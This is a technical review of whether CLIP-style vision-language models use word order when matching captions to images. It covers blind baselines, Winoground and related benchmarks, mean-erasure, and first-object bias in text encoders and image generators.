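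$$S(t, i) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log P(t_k \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{k-1}, i)\right)$$

To get a blind version of the same score, they gave the decoder images of random noise in place of the photograph. The results, in per cent, were:

| Scorer | Uses the photograph | COCO Order | Flickr30k Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, a language model | no | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| Flan-T5, a language model | no | 98.0 | 98.2 |
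| OPT, a language model | no | 97.9 | 98.6 |
| BLIP's decoder, with noise | no | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| BLIP's decoder | yes | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| BLIP's dual encoder | yes | 34.3 | 41.7 |
| BLIP's cross-encoder | yes | 45.1 | 51.3 |

Giving the decoder the real photograph raised its score by only 0.8 points on COCO Order and 0.4 on Flickr30k Order. Even BLIP's cross-encoder scored less than half as high as the blind decoder on COCO Order.

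Lin and colleagues then tried to remove the decoder's preference for ordinary text, known as its language prior. By Bayes' rule, how well the image fits the caption, $P(i \mid t)$, is proportional to $P(t \mid i)/P(t)$ when the image is fixed. They estimated $P(t)$, the probability of the caption without regard to the image, by averaging the decoder's scores over the noise images. They also allowed for a partial correction:

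$$S_\alpha(t, i) = \frac{P(t \mid i)}{P(t)^{\alpha}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the language prior stays in full, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is divided out. Setting $\alpha = 1$ lowered the decoder's score from 99.4% to 32.4% on COCO Order and from 99.5% to 44.5% on Flickr30k Order, about the level of BLIP's dual encoder. No value of $\alpha$ did better than 0 on these tasks. Lin and colleagues explain that the language prior helps when the false captions are unnatural, and hurts when they are fluent and the true caption describes something less common.

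The corrected figures probably understate what the decoder gets from the photograph. Dividing by $P(t)$ tends to inflate the scores of rare texts, as Lin and colleagues point out, and scrambled captions are extremely rare. But the correction lowered the score on ARO's attribute pairs only from 95.3% to 87.9%, where chance is 50%. So the decoder's choices between attributes depended much more on the photograph than its choices between orderings did.

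The uncorrected decoder score was almost perfect on COCO Order but did badly at ordinary retrieval. Its Recall@1 for picking a photograph's caption from the whole COCO test set was 19.7%, compared with 71.9% for BLIP's cross-encoder. Dividing out the prior raised the decoder's Recall@1 to 46.2%.

Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same pattern in models trained only to write captions (*Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, 2023). They trained these models and CLIP-style models on the same billion image-text pairs from the web, with about the same amount of computation. The captioning models scored about 99% on the order tasks and the CLIP-style models between 32% and 46%. Because the data and computation were matched, the difference must come from what the models were trained to do. But a decoder of the same kind that was given no image scored 98.7%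 to 98.8%, so the 99% is no evidence that the captioning models compared the word order with the picture. This is unsurprising because, as Tschannen and colleagues explain, predicting the first words of a caption requires the image, while later words depend more and more on the words before them. After "a white duck spreads its", for example, "wings" is easy to predict without the picture.

### What high and low scores can show

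A high score on the order tasks therefore does not prove that a model checks the caption against the image. This is also true of a dual encoder like CLIP, although it has no decoder. Let $u$ be the embedding of the photograph, $v$ the embedding of a caption, and $\bar{u}$ the average embedding of many photographs. The score can then be split into two parts:

$$u \cdot v = \bar{u} \cdot v + (u - \bar{u}) \cdot v$$

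The first part is the same for every photograph, so it can only make some captions score higher than others. If $\bar{u} \cdot v$ were sufficiently higher for well-formed captions than for scrambled ones, CLIP could get a perfect score on COCO Order even if each photograph were replaced by an unrelated one.

A low score is more informative than a high one. CLIP's text encoder receives the position of every word, and either part of the score could favour the true caption. If accuracy stays near 20%, neither part reliably does so, unless the two cancel out. Such a failure is more telling because the task is easy enough for a small grammar classifier to pass.

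CLIP's accuracy of 46%, or 37% by the other measurement, lies between these cases. Word order affects its scores enough for it to beat guessing, but not enough for it to identify the true caption reliably. The accuracy doesn't show whether CLIP beats chance by using the photograph or through a general preference for normal text. Scoring the five captions against unrelated photographs would help separate the two explanations. Lin and colleagues did something similar for BLIP's decoder, using noise images.

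A model can also score low without misjudging the picture. Suppose a scene has a blue ball and a green chair. The false caption with shuffled nouns and adjectives describes a green ball, which is wrong. The one with reordered trigrams, "a green chair remarkable scene with a blue ball behind", is clumsy but still names the right objects in the right colours. A scorer that measured only how well the content fits the photograph would have little basis for rejecting it. The published accuracy counts an item as failed if any of the four shuffled captions beats the true one, so it doesn't separate models that confuse colours from models that tolerate bad grammar.

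### The case for keeping the tests

Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced the order tasks as a stress test of whether models have any preference for the correct word order, even over "unreasonable" orders. They tested relations and attributes separately, and used the order tasks to find out whether failures there were part of a broader insensitivity to word order. The tasks are still defensible for this purpose. The blind baselines show that the text alone contains enough information to reject the false captions, and CLIP often fails to use that information.

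The defence does not work when researchers use the tasks to measure improvement. Fine-tuning on reordered captions has raised CLIP's score on COCO Order to 86%, but a language model that sees no images scores 98%, so the gain could come entirely from learning to recognise odd text.

One remedy is to use two images and two captions, and to require the model to match both pairs correctly. Lin and colleagues explain that a scorer that ignores the images fails this test because it ranks the same caption higher for both, and so gets only one image right. Udandarao and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, and also recommend using several true and false captions per image and taking the false captions from the same source as the true ones.

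Paired tests, which use two images and two captions, make failures harder to interpret. Anudeep and Poddar (2026) point out in *Where Compositionality Hides* that a model can choose the right caption for each image and still fail because one image gets higher scores than the other with both captions. This cannot happen with only one image. Let $v_0$ and $v_1$ be the embeddings of two captions. For an image $u$, the model's choice depends only on the sign of $u \cdot (v_0 - v_1)$, so anything the two embeddings share cancels out. A test with one image therefore isolates the choice between captions, which is the useful part of the order tasks.

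Shuffling captions cannot test the image encoder on a changed scene, because the photograph stays the same. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) built 1,776 pairs of synthetic but natural-looking images that differ in a single detail, such as the colour of a tin, and gave each image its own caption. All 22 dual encoders they tested performed at or below chance, although these models had done well on earlier benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the pairs exchange a property, position or role between two objects, so the results are better evidence about fine visual detail than about word order.

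Other researchers still use ARO but report blind baselines next to each result, as *Whispers from the Neighbors* does. That paper supplements the usual score with a measure of how similar each candidate caption is to other human captions of the same photograph. This improved results on ARO because it compared texts with each other, but the models did not get better at matching captions to images.

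## Captions with the same words and different meanings

A shuffled caption is often bad English, so a scorer can reject it without the photograph. A swapped caption removes this cue. "The dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog" use the same words and are both grammatical, but for most photographs at most one of them is true. To pick the right one, a model must use the word order to work out which thing is behind the other, then check that against the photograph.

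One of two fluent captions can still be more plausible than the other, which is why baselines that never see the image did well on ARO's attribute pairs. A model can also choose the wrong caption because it fails to detect something in the image, such as a very small dog. The tests below differ mainly in how they deal with these two problems.

### Visual Genome Relation and Attribution

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built the relation and attribute parts of ARO from Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 photographs in which people have labelled the objects, their attributes and their relations. They kept only objects that span at least a quarter of the photograph's width and height, and cropped each photograph to the smallest box containing both objects. They then made a true and a false caption for each image from templates. A true relation caption might be "the horse is eating the grass",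 and the false one swaps the two nouns. A true attribute caption might be "the black jacket and the blue sky", and the false one swaps the two adjectives. They left out symmetric relations such as "next to", because the swapped caption would also be true. This gave 23,937 relation tests and 28,748 attribute tests, each with one image and two captions, so random guessing would score 50% on average.

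CLIP scored 59% on relations and 62% on attributes. The 59% is an average in which every relation has equal weight, so "feeding", with 10 tests, counts as much as "to the left of", with 7,741. "To the left of" and "to the right of" together make up 65% of the relation tests, and CLIP scored 49% on each. If every test counted equally, its accuracy on relations would be a little above 50%.

BLIP, X-VLM and FLAVA also scored between 49% and 52% on left and right. The two relations have the same number of tests, which suggests that each pair of objects appears twice, once as "the cup is to the left of the plate" and once as "the plate is to the right of the cup". A model that always favoured captions starting with "the cup" would then get one right and one wrong, so a fixed preference for some captions would not raise its score. A score near 50% means that the model does not connect left and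 right in the caption with left and right in the picture.

Fixed preferences can help with other relations. For "wearing", the false captions are like "the shirt is wearing the man", which common sense rules out, yet CLIP scored only 47% on these 949 tests. For "on", it scored 52%, compared with 76% for BLIP and 86% for X-VLM. Scores for some verbs were much higher or lower, such as 90% for "feeding" and 10% for "grazing on", but with 10 tests each, these are weak evidence.

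### Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a design with two images a few months before ARO. Each case has two captions with the same words in a different order, and a photograph for each caption. For example, one caption describes a tree inside a shopping cart and the other a shopping cart inside a tree. Four annotators with experience in vision and language research wrote the captions and searched the Getty Images library for matching photographs, producing 400 cases. The swap moves relational words such as verbs, adjectives or prepositions in 233 cases, objects in 141, and both in 26, as in "it's a fire truck" and "it's a truck fire".

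A model scores all four combinations of image and caption. Let $s_{ij}$ be its score for image $i$ with caption $j$, where image 0 belongs with caption 0 and image 1 with caption 1. A case can pass in three ways:

$$\text{Text:}\quad s_{00} > s_{01} \ \text{ and } \ s_{11} > s_{10}$$

$$\text{Image:}\quad s_{00} > s_{10} \ \text{ and } \ s_{11} > s_{01}$$

$$\text{Group:}\quad \text{both Text and Image}$$

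The Text score is the share of cases in which the model picks the right caption for both images, and the Image score is the share in which it picks the right image for both captions. Delisle and Perona call these scores image-to-text and text-to-image, and one analysis of Winoground swaps the definitions of Text and Image.

With random scores, each of the two comparisons in Text succeeds half the time, so chance is 25%. Chance is also 25% for Image, which has two comparisons as well. Group passes only when the two matching scores are the highest two of the four, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orderings, so chance is 16.7%.

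A strict bag-of-words model would do worse than this. It gives both captions the same score for any image, so $s_{00} = s_{01}$ and $s_{10} = s_{11}$. To be correct on Image, it would need both $s_{00} > s_{10}$ and $s_{10} > s_{00}$, which is impossible, so it scores 0% on Image and Group. With ties broken at random, its Text score is 25%. A blind scorer always gets one of the two images wrong, so it scores 0% on Text. We would therefore expect a model that nearly ignores word order to have a Group score below 16.7%.

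Thrush and colleagues tested CLIP, FLAVA and ten other models, and none did much better than chance. Crowd workers did far better, although they too saw only one image and one caption at a time and had to say whether the two matched.

### What else Winoground measures

The annotators were encouraged to be creative, and many of their cases require more than understanding word order. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) went through all 400 cases and tagged those with other difficulties. Some need world knowledge. One requires knowing that a lizard is cold-blooded and a polar bear warm-blooded, and another requires reading the French words for hot and cold. Others depend on something small or blurred in the photograph, or have an odd caption, such as "the water rests below the sail" for a picture of a boat. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models*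 (2023) reports that 19.5% of the cases were tagged as complex reasoning and 12.5% as unusual text.

Some captions fit both photographs to a degree, and only comparing the photographs shows which one the caption fits better. Diwan and colleagues point out that even a perfect respondent could fail these cases if they had to judge each pairing of caption and photograph separately.

The tags explain part of CLIP's failure. Its Image and Group scores were 0% on the 38 cases tagged as hard to see. But on the 171 cases with no tag, CLIP also failed to beat chance on at least one of the three scores. It beat chance on all three only in cases whose captions use the same words with different meanings, as in idioms like "fishing for compliments". The two captions in such a case are about different things, so a model can tell them apart without working out who does what to whom.

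Diwan and colleagues also used Winoground as an ordinary retrieval dataset, ranking all 800 images for each caption. CLIP ranked the right image first for 32.9% of captions, in the top two for 54.4% and in the top ten for 81.3%, compared with a 1.25% chance of reaching the top ten at random. So it usually found the right kind of picture, but when the right image was in the top two, it came first 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between the two.

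### SugarCrepe and ColorSwap

Like ARO, SugarCrepe pairs one image with two captions. To make the false captions plausible, Hsieh and colleagues had a language model write fluent, sensible ones instead of filling in templates, and then filtered the items against blind scorers as described earlier.

*No Hard Negatives Required* (Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that the false captions are of three types. If the true caption is "a white cat beside a black dog", adding words might give "a white cat beside a black dog and a ball", replacing one might give "a white cat beside a brown dog", and swapping two gives "a black cat beside a white dog". Each type has versions for different kinds of word.

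Only the swaps in SugarCrepe test word order, because in the other two types the captions contain different words. The overall SugarCrepe score is therefore a poor measure of how a model handles word order. Anudeep and Poddar found that choosing the shorter caption is correct about 99% of the time when the false caption has an added word. There are 245 swaps of objects and 666 swaps of attributes, and in 790 of these 911 pairs the two captions have the same length.

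*ColorSwap* (Burapacheep, Gaur and colleagues, 2024) uses two images and two captions per case, as Winoground does, but swaps only the colours. Its 1,000 cases consist of automatically generated captions and images that people checked. Colours are easier to see than most of what Winoground tests, and the cases need no world knowledge, so a failure is more likely to be one of binding. However, ColorSwap doesn't test relations, and its images are generated. GPT-4V and LLaVA, which process image and text together, scored 72% and 42% on ColorSwap's main measure for such models.

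### Scores in October 2026

Delisle and Perona made the most complete recent comparison, running 22 dual encoders on CompoSET and nine older benchmarks. The table shows results for four of the models on seven of the benchmarks, in per cent. The SigLIP and SigLIP 2 results are for the SO400M versions. DreamLIP is a CLIP-like model trained on several short pieces of detailed machine-written captions for each image.

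| Benchmark | Chance | CLIP ViT-B/32 | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 | DreamLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 16.7 | 7.5 | 12.2 | 15.2 | 11.5 |
| ColorSwap | 16.7 | 8.7 | 37.0 | 39.7 | 61.0 |
| CompoSET | 16.7 | 4.4 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 13.7 |
| What's Up | 16.7 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| MMVP | 16.7 | 8.1 | 28.9 | 31.1 | 16.3 |
| BiVLC | 16.7 | 47.2 | 60.0 | 49.5 | 53.9 |
| SugarCrepe | 50.0 | 78.6 | 83.6 | 84.3 | 81.5 |

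The first six rows are Group scores, and the SugarCrepe row is plain accuracy. What's Up tests prepositions such as "on" and "under" with two objects. MMVP uses pairs of images that look different to people but similar to CLIP. BiVLC extends SugarCrepe with an image generated from each false caption. The other three benchmarks are NaturalBench, ColorBench and SugarCrepe++.

Newer dual encoders have improved a lot on ColorSwap but little on Winoground. DreamLIP passes seven times as many ColorSwap cases as CLIP, while SigLIP 2, which has the best Winoground score of the 22 models, still scores below 16.7%. The high scores on BiVLC and SugarCrepe are weaker evidence of sensitivity to word order, because most of their false captions contain different words from the true ones.

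CompoSET allows a direct comparison between detecting a colour and matching it to the right object, because some of its edits change one colour and others swap the colours of two objects in the same set of scenes. The 22 models had Group scores ranging from 17.2% to 52.4% when one colour changed. When two colours were swapped, DreamLIP scored 18.6% and the other 21 models scored 5.8% or less. None of the 14 models with published results by type of edit scored above 1% on position swaps.

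The low scores on colour swaps do not establish Delisle and Perona's conclusion that the models systematically prefer the wrong pairing, because a model can fail Group almost every time without any such preference. The two images in a CompoSET pair are nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.986 in CLIP's embedding space. The caption that scores higher for one image will usually score higher for the other too, which is enough to fail Text and therefore Group.

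In the What's Up analysis, CLIP correctly chose "on" over "under" 92.2% of the time but correctly chose "under" over "on" only 22.3% of the time, because it tended to favour "on" whatever the picture showed. Its average over all the prepositions was 51.2%, about chance, while its Group score was close to zero.

### Why two papers give CLIP different Winoground scores

For CLIP ViT-B/32 on Winoground, Delisle and Perona report a Group score of 7.5% (30 of 400 cases), while Anudeep and Poddar report 9.0% (36 cases). Neither paper explains the difference. Both teams used the same released weights and the same strict scoring rule, so the difference must come from how they ran the model or prepared the data.

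There are two known differences. Delisle and Perona loaded the models with a software package called OpenCLIP and took Winoground from its official copy. Anudeep and Poddar prepared the images with the processor that comes with each released model, and used another copy of the dataset. The copy alone is unlikely to be the reason, because the two papers agree on SigLIP, at 10.2% and 12.2% for its two versions after rounding. They disagree on OpenAI's CLIP models, and not only on Winoground:

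| Group score, per cent | Delisle and Perona | Anudeep and Poddar |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, Winoground | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, Winoground | 6.8 | 7.25 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, ColorSwap | 8.7 | 12.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, ColorSwap | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| SigLIP SO400M, Winoground | 12.2 | 12.25 |
| SigLIP SO400M, ColorSwap | 37.0 | 37.0 |

This suggests a small difference in how the OpenAI models were handled, such as how the images were resized or the numerical precision. The two captions' scores are often so close that a tiny change can reverse a choice. The gap of six cases doesn't affect the conclusions, since both figures are far below chance. It is also small compared with the uncertainty from having only 400 cases. Delisle and Perona give a range of 5.3% to 10.5% for their figure.

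### Models that process image and text together

Delisle and Perona also tested six models that take in the image and the text together, on 200 CompoSET cases. For three open models, they scored captions by probability, as Lin and colleagues did with BLIP's decoder. For three commercial models, they asked the model to choose between two options, and asked again with the options in reverse order, because the models favoured one position. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, chose the right image 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30.0% when it came second. The scores, in per cent, were:

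| Model | Group | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 1.5 | 30.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.5 | 36.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0 | 64.5 | 16.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.0 | 46.5 | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5 | 71.5 | 47.0 |

Chance is again 25% for Text and Image. For Group it is 16.7% for the open models, but a model that guessed each of the four answers separately would get all four right about 6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about three times as well as the best dual encoder, and all three commercial models were much better at choosing captions than at choosing images. Stronger commercial models have come out since, so current systems would probably score higher.

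LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2-VL have Image scores close to zero because some images make any caption more probable than other images do, so both captions get their higher score with the same image. This has little to do with word order. Dual encoders have a similar problem, and Anudeep and Poddar worked out how much of CLIP's failure on Winoground it explains.

### Removing what the two captions share

Anudeep and Poddar studied how one photograph can score higher than the other with both captions, even when CLIP chooses the right caption for each photograph. For example, if both captions mention a mug and some grass, one photograph may show them more clearly.

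Suppose the scores are these:

| | Caption 0 | Caption 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 0 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Image 1 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Each image scores highest with its own caption, so Text passes. But caption 1 scores 0.30 with image 0 and only 0.28 with its own image, so Image fails, and so does Group. If we subtract each image's average score (0.305 for image 0 and 0.275 for image 1), the matching pairs get 0.005, the mismatched pairs get −0.005, and all four comparisons are correct.

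Anudeep and Poddar do nearly the same thing with the embeddings themselves, in an operation they call mean-erasure. Let $v_0$ and $v_1$ be the embeddings of the two captions, and split them into their mean and half their difference:

$$\bar{v} = \tfrac{1}{2}(v_0 + v_1), \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{2}(v_0 - v_1)$$

so that $v_0 = \bar{v} + d$ and $v_1 = \bar{v} - d$. The mean holds what the captions share, and $d$ holds what distinguishes them. Because both embeddings have length one, the two parts are at right angles:

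$$\bar{v} \cdot d = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\lVert v_0 \rVert^2 - \lVert v_1 \rVert^2\right) = 0$$

Mean-erasure removes from an image embedding $u$ the part that points along $\bar{v}$:

$$u' = u - \frac{u \cdot \bar{v}}{\lVert \bar{v} \rVert^2}\,\bar{v}$$

The new vector has $u' \cdot \bar{v} = 0$. Since $d$ is at right angles to $\bar{v}$, the subtraction does not affect the product with $d$, so $u' \cdot d = u \cdot d$. After division by the length of $u'$, written $r = \lVert u' \rVert$, the image's scores with the two captions are

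$$\frac{u' \cdot v_0}{r} = \frac{u \cdot d}{r}, \qquad \frac{u' \cdot v_1}{r} = -\frac{u \cdot d}{r}$$

The first caption's similarity to the image minus the second's is $2\,u \cdot d$ before the operation and $2\,u \cdot d / r$ afterwards. Since $r$ is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so the model chooses the same caption and the Text score cannot change.

The last step is to show that Group now equals Text. Suppose a case passes Text. Then image 0 scores higher with caption 0 and image 1 scores higher with caption 1, so $u_0 \cdot d > 0$ and $u_1 \cdot d < 0$. After mean-erasure, caption 0 has a positive score with image 0 and a negative score with image 1, and caption 1 has the reverse. Each caption therefore scores higher with its own image, so the case also passes Image and hence Group. Conversely, every case that passes Group passes Text by definition. The proof assumes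 only that the captions' embeddings are not exact opposites and that neither image embedding lies exactly along their mean.

### The effect on Winoground

Anudeep and Poddar applied this to five models, with these results in per cent:

| Model | Text | Image | Group | Group after mean-erasure | Right pairing beats swapped one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 31.0 | 11.25 | 9.0 | 31.0 | 64.5 |
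| CLIP ViT-B/32 (LAION) | 35.0 | 11.25 | 8.25 | 35.0 | 66.25 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 28.25 | 10.5 | 7.25 | 28.25 | 65.5 |
| SigLIP base | 33.0 | 13.0 | 10.25 | 33.0 | 67.25 |
| SigLIP SO400M | 37.25 | 16.5 | 12.25 | 37.25 | 70.0 |
| Chance | 25 | 25 | 16.7 | 25 | 50 |

Mean-erasure raised CLIP ViT-B/32's Group score from 9% to 31%. Some of that rise comes from an easier test, because the Group score after mean-erasure is the same as the Text score, for which chance is 25% rather than 16.7%. CLIP was well below chance before mean-erasure and is 6 points above it afterwards. On ColorSwap, the same model rose from 12.0% to 35.7%, and SigLIP SO400M rose from 37.0% to 67.3%.

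The last column of the table compares the sum of the two matching scores, $s_{00} + s_{11}$, with the sum of the two mismatched ones, $s_{01} + s_{10}$. If one image tends to score higher with both captions, that raises both sums equally and doesn't affect the comparison. CLIP ViT-B/32 gave the right pairing the higher sum in 258 of the 400 cases. A strict bag-of-words model would produce a tie every time, so CLIP responds to word order.

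The same sums show how often the offset causes a failure. A case passes Image only if half the difference between the sums is larger than the gap between the two images' average scores. In the example above, half the difference is 0.01 and the gap is 0.03, so the case fails. CLIP ViT-B/32 failed Image in 355 cases. In 213 of them (60%), the right pairing had the higher sum, but the gap between the images was too large. The share was between 60% and 64% for all five models.

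Mean-erasure helps diagnose failures but does little for a search engine, because it requires knowing both candidate captions in advance. When Anudeep and Poddar instead removed the mean of an unrelated pair of captions, the Group score fell to 7.0%. Removing the mean of the two captions that scored highest for each image gave 14.5%, but using sixteen captions gave only 8.75%.

### The failures that remain

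The Group score of 9% thus makes CLIP look worse at word order than it is. But its choice of captions still supports the bag-of-words reading. CLIP ViT-B/32 chose the wrong caption for at least one of the two images in 276 of the 400 cases (69%), and an adjustment that doesn't change which captions it chooses can't fix these errors. Random guessing would get at least one caption wrong in 75% of cases. If the two choices in each case were independent, a Text score of 31% would mean that CLIP picked the right caption for about 56% of the images, similar to its results on Visual Genome.

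CLIP passed the Text test in 35.5% of the cases that swap objects, but in only 22.7% of the 233 cases that swap relational words, slightly below the 25% expected by chance. It passed 80.8% of the cases that swap both, but there are only 26 of these. So on Winoground, as with left and right in Visual Genome, CLIP shows no sign of using word order to work out relations.

Not all of the 69% is about word order, because Diwan and colleagues identified other difficulties. One of the remaining failures requires the model to count whether a picture shows more skiers or more snowboarders. Another requires it to tell who is kissing whom, which is the kind of distinction the test was meant to measure.

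A model that processes image and text together can get more of these choices right than CLIP with the same image encoder. LLaVA-1.5 receives CLIP ViT-L/14's vectors for individual image patches rather than its single final embedding. Anudeep and Poddar asked LLaVA-1.5 whether each caption matched each image and used the probability of "yes" as the score. It had a Text score of 46.75%, compared with 28.25% for CLIP ViT-L/14, and a Group score of 30.0% without mean-erasure.

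## Reordering that keeps the meaning

Swapping the nouns in "a dog and a cat" doesn't change the meaning, whereas swapping them in "the horse is eating the grass" makes a true caption false. An encoder that represented only meaning would therefore give "a dog and a cat" and "a cat and a dog" the same score with any image, and so would a strict bag-of-words encoder. CLIP's scores for the two differ, and such differences are sometimes large enough that it chooses a false caption over a true one.

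### The first object in a list

Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, tested the text encoder without any images. Their captions simply listed objects, joined by "and". They compared the embedding of each list with the embeddings of captions that named a single object, and recorded which of the listed objects came closest. If position made no difference, each place in a list of four would win about 25% of the time. The shares, in per cent, were:

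| Text encoder | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 50.3 | 20.7 | 14.5 | 6.8 |
| CLIP (LAION) | 64.0 | 21.6 | 10.7 | 3.8 |
| CLIP (DataComp) | 71.1 | 16.3 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| CLIP with two-way attention | 44.0 | 23.7 | 18.1 | 14.2 |
| SigLIP | 58.1 | 21.2 | 11.0 | 9.7 |
| SBERT | 29.0 | 19.8 | 17.5 | 33.6 |
| SimCSE | 27.6 | 19.1 | 17.8 | 34.8 |

For the last two, which are sentence encoders trained only on text, the last object came closest most often. For all the models trained on image-caption pairs, it was the first object. The effect was weaker for OpenAI's CLIP on real COCO captions, at 35% for the first object and 20% to 22% for each of the others.

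The size of the bias is less certain than it looks in the table. Abbasi and colleagues ran the same test on lists of simple shapes, and some of their accuracies for pairs come in steps of 1/153, which suggests a set of 153 captions. That is too few to contain every pair of their 17 shapes in both orders, so part of the apparent preference for the first position may be a preference for particular shapes. In one setting, with extra description between two shapes, the bias reversed and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 retrieved the second shape 61% of the time.

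### Choosing a caption after a harmless reordering

To test whether the bias affects matching, Abbasi and colleagues rendered pictures of two to five everyday objects, one larger than the rest. Each false caption replaced one object with something not in the picture. In the first version of the test, the true caption began with the largest object and the false caption began with the object not in the picture. In the second version, these objects came last. OpenAI's CLIP chose the true caption 99.6% of the time in the first version and 52.2% in the second. On COCO photographs, with captions rewritten by GPT-4o, its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 26.4%.

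This design changes two things at once, because the second version puts the most visible object last in the true caption and also puts the error last in the false caption, where it carries less weight. A companion study, *Analyzing CLIP's Performance Limitations in Multi-Object Scenarios* (2025), describes a cleaner test, in which the true and false captions both begin with the largest object and differ only in the last one. CLIP chose correctly 80.5% of the time. Moving the largest object to the end of the true caption, without making it false, lowered this to 60.7%. The LAION-trained CLIP fell from 82.8% to 50.6%, and SigLIP from 84.7% to 74.1%. NegCLIP, a CLIP model that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned on swapped captions, fell from 76.7% to 46.9%.

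Abbasi and colleagues also tried a fix that splits each caption into one short caption per object and combines their embeddings. Accuracy on the harder version of their test rose from 52.2% to 88.6% for OpenAI's CLIP and from 72.4% to 99.1% for SigLIP. The fix works by discarding the order of the objects, so the text embedding becomes more like a strict bag of words. It suits captions that only list objects, but it would lose the relation between the objects in one like "the dog is chasing the horse".

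### Where the preference comes from

CLIP's text encoder favours the first object named, and so does the version with two-way attention, though less strongly. One-way attention, which lets words draw only on earlier ones, may therefore explain some of the bias, but probably not all of it. Abbasi and colleagues argue that the bias starts in the image encoder and reaches the text encoder through the contrastive loss. A large object covers more image patches, so it has more influence on the image embedding. When they compared COCO photographs with the names of the objects in them, the name of the largest of four objects was the closest match 51% of the time. If captions also tend to name large objects first, training will push the text embedding towards the object named first.

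To check whether captions tend to mention larger objects early, researchers sampled 200,000 image-text pairs from LAION, used the language model Llama 3 to pick out the objects in each caption, and measured each object's area in the image with a segmentation tool. The largest object usually came early in the caption. They also tested a LAION-trained CLIP at five points in its training, from 2 billion to 10 billion examples, and the share of lists in which the first object came closest rose throughout.

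This evidence fits the explanation but does not prove it, since many other things change during training. Training a CLIP model on captions that name their objects in random order would test the explanation directly.

The captions also give a reason to doubt that a good encoder should treat the two orders alike. If people tend to name the larger thing first, "a dog and a cat" and "a cat and a dog" mean the same thing but give slightly different evidence about the photograph. A model trained to match captions to photographs can match them better by using that difference.

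### Prompt order in image generators

Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates images from the output of CLIP's text encoder, so the word order of a prompt can affect the image. In *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024) ran it on 400 prompts of the form "a cat and a dog", using 17 animals, then swapped the animals in each prompt and ran it again with the same random seeds. Only about 12% of the images contained both animals. In the original order, 46.0% contained only the first-named animal and 20.0% only the second. After the swap, 47.0% contained only the animal now named first and 21.8% only the one now named second. Since every pair appeared in both orders, the particular animals cannot explain the preference for the first-named one.

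Chen and colleagues attribute the bias toward the first animal to one-way attention. In "a cat and a dog", the vector for "dog" contains information about the cat, but not the reverse. They tested this by replacing the second animal's vector with the one from a prompt that named only that animal. The first animal then appeared alone 1.45 times as often as the second, down from 2.3 times, so the mixing seems to explain part of the bias. But the share of images with both animals also fell, from 12.3% to 7.0%.

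This does not contradict the result for the CLIP with two-way attention, because a CLIP score uses only the end token's vector, while Stable Diffusion uses the vectors of all the tokens. When Chen and colleagues hid the vectors of all the words and left only the start, end and padding tokens, the second animal appeared alone more often than the first (42.0% to 33.3%). The first-object bias of the final embedding is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the bias in the pictures.

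The effect is smaller but still clear with longer lists. Abbasi and colleagues generated images from 1,000 prompts with four objects each and counted the objects with an automatic detector. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the first object in 57.7% of images and the fourth in 35.4%. The later SD-XL drew the first in 79.2% and the fourth in 64.0%.

Prompt order also affects where image generators place objects. In *Order Is Not Layout*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave nine image generators prompts that named two objects without giving their positions. All nine tended to put the first on the left, in about 76% of usable images for SD-XL and about 96% for Qwen-Image, the highest rate. When prompts named things with a fixed layout, such as the 9 and the 3 on a clock face, the models got the layout right 80% to 94% of the time if the left-hand item came first, and 14% to 28% of the time if the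 right-hand item did.

This habit may again come from the training data. In 89.2% of 23,020 LAION image-caption pairs showing two things clearly side by side, the thing named first was on the left. To weaken the link, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-Image on 2,000 examples that paired a caption with both an image and its mirror image. This reduced the share of images with the first-named thing on the left from about 96% to about 75%. Not all of these generators rely on CLIP, so the habit is not unique to CLIP's text encoder.

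### Early sentences in long descriptions

The position of whole sentences matters too. Lavoie and colleagues put copies of "This is a photo." in front of the first two sentences of DOCCI descriptions, and retrieval got worse. Truncation is not the main reason, because those two sentences averaged 46.6 tokens, well under CLIP's limit of 77.

The first sentence of a DOCCI description is usually a summary, which makes it hard to separate the effect of its position from the effect of its content. Deleting this sentence lowered Long-CLIP's retrieval performance by 17.1%, and swapping it with the fourth sentence lowered performance by 9.7%, more than half as much. Long-CLIP also gave the true image a higher average score with the summary alone (0.320) than with the whole description (0.308).

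Changing the architecture did little to help. TULIP, which encodes the distances between words instead of their absolute positions, still lost 7.3% when the first and fourth sentences were swapped. Long-CLIP lost 11.0% when its text embedding was averaged over all tokens, compared with 10.4% for the ordinary version, which takes the embedding from the end-of-text token.

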